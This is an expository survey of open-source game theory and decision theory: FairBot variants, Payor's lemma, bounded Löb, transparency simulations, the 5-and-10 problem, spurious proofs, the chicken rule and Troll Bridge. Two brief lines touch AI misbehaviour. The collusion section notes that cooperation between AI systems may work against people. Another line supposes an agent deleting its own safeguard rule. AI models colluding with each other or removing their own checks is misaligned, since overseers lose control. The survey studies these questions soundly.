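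A less artificial problem is WaitFairBot, a version of FairBot with a delay K. At heights up to K, it defects whatever its opponent does. If K is large enough, an opponent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defecting by then, so WaitFairBot never begins to cooperate. WaitFairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot. A modal agent can therefore miss a chance for mutual cooperation by settling on defection before a slower program would start to cooperate.

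The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case because it has one obvious outcome to cooperate on. If two programs have to divide $10, and each agrees only if it can prove that the other will accept $4 or less, they will not reach a deal. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems like this one without solving them.

### Payor's lemma

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem, suggested by Andrew Critch. It uses a lemma named after James Payor: if ⊢ □(□E → E) → E, then ⊢ E. The lemma's proof takes five lines.

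1. E → (□E → E), by ordinary logic.
2. □E → □(□E → E), by boxing and distribution.
3. □E → E, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. □(□E → E), by boxing line 3.
5. E, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, which means that if everyone's cooperation is provable, then everyone cooperates. The hypothesis of the lemma follows from the programs' code, so everyone cooperates, however large the group is.

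In GL, □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, so these programs act like programs that look for a proof of E. *Is there only one FairBot?* discusses several definitions that are equivalent in this way. But Payor's proof is simpler than Löb's because it needs no self-referential sentence or iteration rule, and line 2 needs only a weak form of distribution: if E → F is a theorem, then so is □E → □F. This rule still holds if □ means "has a probability of at least 99%", because whatever follows from E is at least as probable as E. A reasoner that knows this about its own probabilities can therefore use Payor's lemma even though Löb's theorem fails for it.

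### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's FairBot_k checks only those of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself". PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, because this follows from FairBot_k's code.

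Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem then implies that PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, so two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough. The proof is short enough to find because it is a general argument about all k at once, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. It doesn't have to trace the other program's search through every proof of up to k characters. Two FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program searches a little further when its opponent's code is longer.

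The theorem also covers search limits other than k, as long as they grow fast enough with k. Critch published the theorem in a journal article, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, affecting the part about other search limits, while checking open problems for Levine. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. Levine says the theorem requires "internal domination", which presumably means that the formal system itself must be able to prove that the limit grows fast enough.

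Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. Levine poses the open problem of how long the shortest proof of P can be if the shortest proof of □P → P has k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a threshold for FairBot. Levine suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a different worry, that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and no real search would reach a threshold that was one of these. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved a version in which the threshold is an ordinary natural number. They chose a specific proof system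 and checked their results in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. A. M. Berns had already formalised modal agents in Lean, but without limits on proof length. The new formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Duclaux and colleagues consider the proof search impractical to run, so they prove what the programs would do rather than run them.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

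The formalisation also settles how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other, which had been an open question since 2022. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is another name for FairBot_k. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When they meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

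The proof relies on a symmetry between cooperating and defecting. Duclaux and colleagues add two constants to PA, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom leaves open which is which, so swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the two actions in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.

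Suppose DupocBot cooperated with CupodBot. By the symmetry, CupodBot would defect, so DupocBot would be cooperating with a defector, which is impossible if the system is sound. Therefore DupocBot defects, and by the symmetry CupodBot cooperates.

CupodBot therefore never finds a proof that DupocBot defects, even though DupocBot does defect, so any such proof must have more than k symbols. Proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search allows, which is a problem for a bounded PrudentBot. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. If both programs have the same limit k, nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. Finding one would settle an open problem by showing that the system can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of length about n. If no short enough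 proof exists, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters, which here would presumably mean a much higher limit for the second check.

### When programs know less about each other

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. They conclude only that intelligent agents can cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, not that they will.

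Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their opponents. If players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only equilibrium outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So partial information helps only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act.

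Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They measured transparency from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity), and let more successful programs become more common over time. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. These results assume that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single clear threshold. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that limiting what AI systems can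 learn about each other may help prevent collusion, since cooperation between them is not always good for people.

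## How an agent can prove itself into the worse choice

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and what each bill is worth, and it never proves anything false. It should take the $10, but some reasonable-looking designs take the $5.

The problem comes from how PA treats "if". To compare the bills, a proof-based agent looks for proofs of sentences like "if I take the 10, I get 10". In PA, "if P, then Q" is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent does not take the 10, both "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0" are true. An agent that can prove it won't take the 10 can therefore prove both.

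### The standard example

Write A for the bill the agent takes and U for the money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that the 5 pays more than the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. One sentence that would make it take the 5 is

S: (A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0).

It seems that S could not have a proof, since the 10 really is worth 10. But PA can prove that if S is provable, then S is true:

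1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then the agent finds this proof, or another proof that the 5 pays more, so A=5.
3. The agent gets the bill it takes, so U=5, and the first half of S is true.
4. A=10 is false, so the second half of S is true as well.

This gives ⊢ □S → S, so by Löb's theorem ⊢ S. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5. (If the search has a length limit, the argument needs the bounded version of the theorem.)

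The statement PA proved, "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and points out that more thinking won't correct the mistake, since every line of the proof is valid.

### Is the agent rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for a proof of one odd sentence, and to take the 5 if it finds one, was always likely to do badly. A more natural agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and act on the first one it found. Line 2 would then fail, because even if S had a proof, the agent might first find the ordinary proof that the 10 pays more. *Embedded Agency* admits to having "slightly cheated" on this point. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the 10, because the ordinary proof is very short.

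Slepnev had already shown that a more natural agent can fail too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from a separate program, the proof searcher. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it chooses by its own means. Action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields 10. But the searcher is malicious and looks only for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5". If X has a proof, the searcher finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The searcher therefore gives the agent a valid proof of X, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

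This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a long calculation has to run before the 10 is paid out. An ordinary proof that the 10 is better must follow that calculation, which makes it longer, but the spurious proof can skip it. A search that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out how much the search order matters in one model. The agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given sentence has a proof. For each bill, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this bill, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff.

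Suppose the agent tests a utility of 0 first for taking the 10, and a utility of 5 first for taking the 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, PA would also prove A=10 → U=0. The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and take the 5. A proof that the agent doesn't take the 10 would therefore make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead tests a utility of 10 first for taking the 10, it records 10 and chooses correctly.

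The objection is right that the failure is not inevitable. A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* accepts this and treats the problem as a test, which researchers often have to modify an algorithm to apply. Still, it is a bad sign if an agent's choice depends on the order in which it examines valid proofs.

### Maximizers, satisficers and fallback options

An agent's vulnerability to spurious proofs also depends on what it has to prove before it acts. In a December 2013 note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein observes that a utility maximizer has to assign a payoff to every action, including those it will not take. It can therefore rely on a conditional that is true only because it doesn't take the action.

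A satisficer takes any action it can prove meets a set standard, such as paying at least 7. To take the 5, it would need a proof of A=5 → U≥7. But it would then take the 5 and get 5, so the theorem would be false, and a sound system has no false theorems. The tiling agents, which need only a proof that their chosen action meets the goal, are safe for the same reason. However, a satisficer has no reason to look for anything better, so if its standard were 3, it might take the 5 without any spurious proof.

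Fallenstein shows that the problem affects "meliorizers" as well as idealised maximizers. A meliorizer has a fallback option and abandons it only for an action that provably yields more. It doesn't have to prove that the action is the best one available, which real agents can rarely do. The standard agent above is a meliorizer whose fallback is the 10. Once it switches to the 5, its claim about what the 10 would have yielded is vacuously true.

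### Playing chicken with the universe

To block spurious proofs, Vladimir Nesov suggested that an agent should immediately take any action it proves it will not take. The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) applies this rule before it compares any payoffs.

Suppose PA proved A=10 → U=0 about this agent. PA can also prove A=10 → U=10 from how the bills pay out, and together these imply that the agent does not take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore, if PA is sound, the agent can prove only the real payoffs, and it takes the 10 without ever having to use the rule.

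In Benson-Tilsen's model, the only search strategy that guarantees the best action is to test the highest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could. Slepnev's agent also needs a halting oracle, and it can't choose at all unless every action has a provable payoff, which is often not the case in games against other reasoners.

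### Searching every proof

In *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, the agent collects every function f for which PA proves U = f(A), instead of stopping at the first proof. It then assigns each action the highest payoff that any of these functions gives it. The true function is among them, so the 10 is assigned at least 10, even if a spurious function gives it 0. The agent would take the 5 only if one of these functions gave the 5 at least 10, but then it would get 5, contradicting a theorem of PA.

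This works without the chicken rule, but no ordinary program can search every proof. According to a reply under the post, nobody knows whether the problem comes back when the search has a length limit. A computable version, modal UDT, uses the provability logic GL. But it needs the whole decision problem written as a modal formula, and the reply adds that our world looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules.

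### Bets that nobody ever settles

Since most decisions involve uncertainty, an agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected payoff conditional on taking it, but this is undefined if the action has probability 0.

In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, Pruss (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve source code. A coin pays you $5 for heads and $1 for tails, and before the flip you can leave it fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. Leaving it fair is worth $3 on average and loading it is worth $2, so a perfectly rational agent leaves it fair. If you know that you are perfectly rational, you give loading the coin a probability of 0. But then the expected payoff given that you load the coin is undefined, so you have nothing to compare the $3 with.

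If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, it can make the calculation, but the result can still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it will take the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it goes left. If it always goes left for this reason, it never finds out whether the right path is better.

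Logical inductors, which learn probabilities for sentences from a market of bets, may fail to correct such errors, as Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). Imagine an agent that faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff according to the market. One trader, which holds most of the market's money, bets every day that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10. Other traders have too little money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bet about the 5 is accurate, and its bet about the 10 is void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

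A comment under Garrabrant's post points out that an inductor can solve this example if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved, because the payoff from taking the 10 is easy to prove. The difficulty remains when the agent has to learn from experience what its actions lead to.

The agent could instead occasionally choose an action at random, so that it tries every action. It would then sometimes take the 10, the trader would lose its bet, and the agent would learn to take the 10 almost every time. But an agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous while exploring. Random actions can also have different consequences from the same actions taken on purpose. *Embedded Agency* describes a security guard whose prospective employer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, so the guard learns that stealing is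 profitable. If it then stole habitually, the employer would foresee this and not hire it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that have to predict themselves. These oracles answer at random where any definite answer would be contradictory. This doesn't by itself help with the 5-and-10 problem, because an agent can expect to take the 5 and then take it without contradiction.

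### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that also defeats the chicken rule, and Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of +10 or stay where it is for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge blows it up and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

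If PA is consistent, the agent could cross safely. But it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose I cross anyway.
2. Staying provably pays 0, so I must also have proved that crossing pays 0 or +10.
3. PA can check the calculation that made me cross, so it proves that I cross, and therefore that I get two different payoffs.
4. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.

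So the statement "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent does not cross.

The proof still works if we add the chicken rule, which gives the agent one more possible reason to cross, namely that PA has proved it won't. If the agent crossed for that reason, PA would have proved something that a calculation refutes, so PA would again be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge.

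A commenter on the post sees nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. An agent that crosses only with a proof that crossing is safe would first have to prove its own consistency, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Demski agrees that such an agent can reasonably refuse to cross, but objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because he thinks that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate. In the discussion, Demski concedes that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad for independent reasons, but the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because of those expected mistakes.

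The agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend when it uses probabilities, because it could then cross as a calculated risk. Suppose it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, but crosses immediately if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that second reason. A similar Löbian proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it refuses to cross even if the explosion would reduce its payoff by only 0.000001 and the payoff for a safe crossing were still 10.

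Random exploration doesn't help if the troll counts it as a dumb reason too. In the version with a logical inductor, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

Demski calls this a catch-22. Agents without something like the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents with it fail at Troll Bridge. He also grants that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

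### What "if I took the 10" should mean

If an agent's code determines that it takes the 5, then "this code takes the 10" is mathematically impossible, like 1+2=5. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. On the orthodox view, all counterpossibles are true, so an agent could not use them to compare its options. Timothy Williamson defends this view for its theoretical virtues. Jenny argues against it in *Counterpossibles in Science* (2016), with examples from computability theory, where mathematicians routinely ask what else a program could compute if it could solve an unsolvable problem.

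Some people think the 5-and-10 problem is less deep than this. One commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes it to using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual "if", just so that existing proof systems can be used. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't tell us how to evaluate the counterfactual "if".

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Under this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. The function has only one output, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the theory's defenders admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein had tried to formalize such reasoning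 with both graphical models and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

Changing the agent may avoid impossible suppositions. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that, for each action, an agent should consider a copy of itself with its code altered to take that action. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly argues for "raw counterfactuals", which avoid assuming that a function has an output it doesn't have. But according to *Embedded Agency*, we can swap in a different agent only after dividing the world into the agent and everything else, and most of the difficulty is in making this division. It is easy for someone who writes down a decision problem from outside, but much harder for an agent that is part of the world and may have copies elsewhere in it.

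Pruss considers taking probabilities under a supposition as basic, so that they exist even for actions with probability 0. One way to do this is with Judea Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. A commenter on Pruss's post replies that this still forces the agent to do something it cannot do. If you get an extra cent for being incapable of irrationality, and you know that you qualify, then loading the coin seems worth $2.01. But loading it would show that you don't qualify, which makes it worth $2.00.

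*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no payoffs for untaken actions. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. In a repeated 5-and-10 problem, "take the 10 and get 10" would pass every such test, so the agent would come to take the 10 almost every time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard, but the standard covers only what an agent learns in the long run, not what it should do the first time it sees the two bills.
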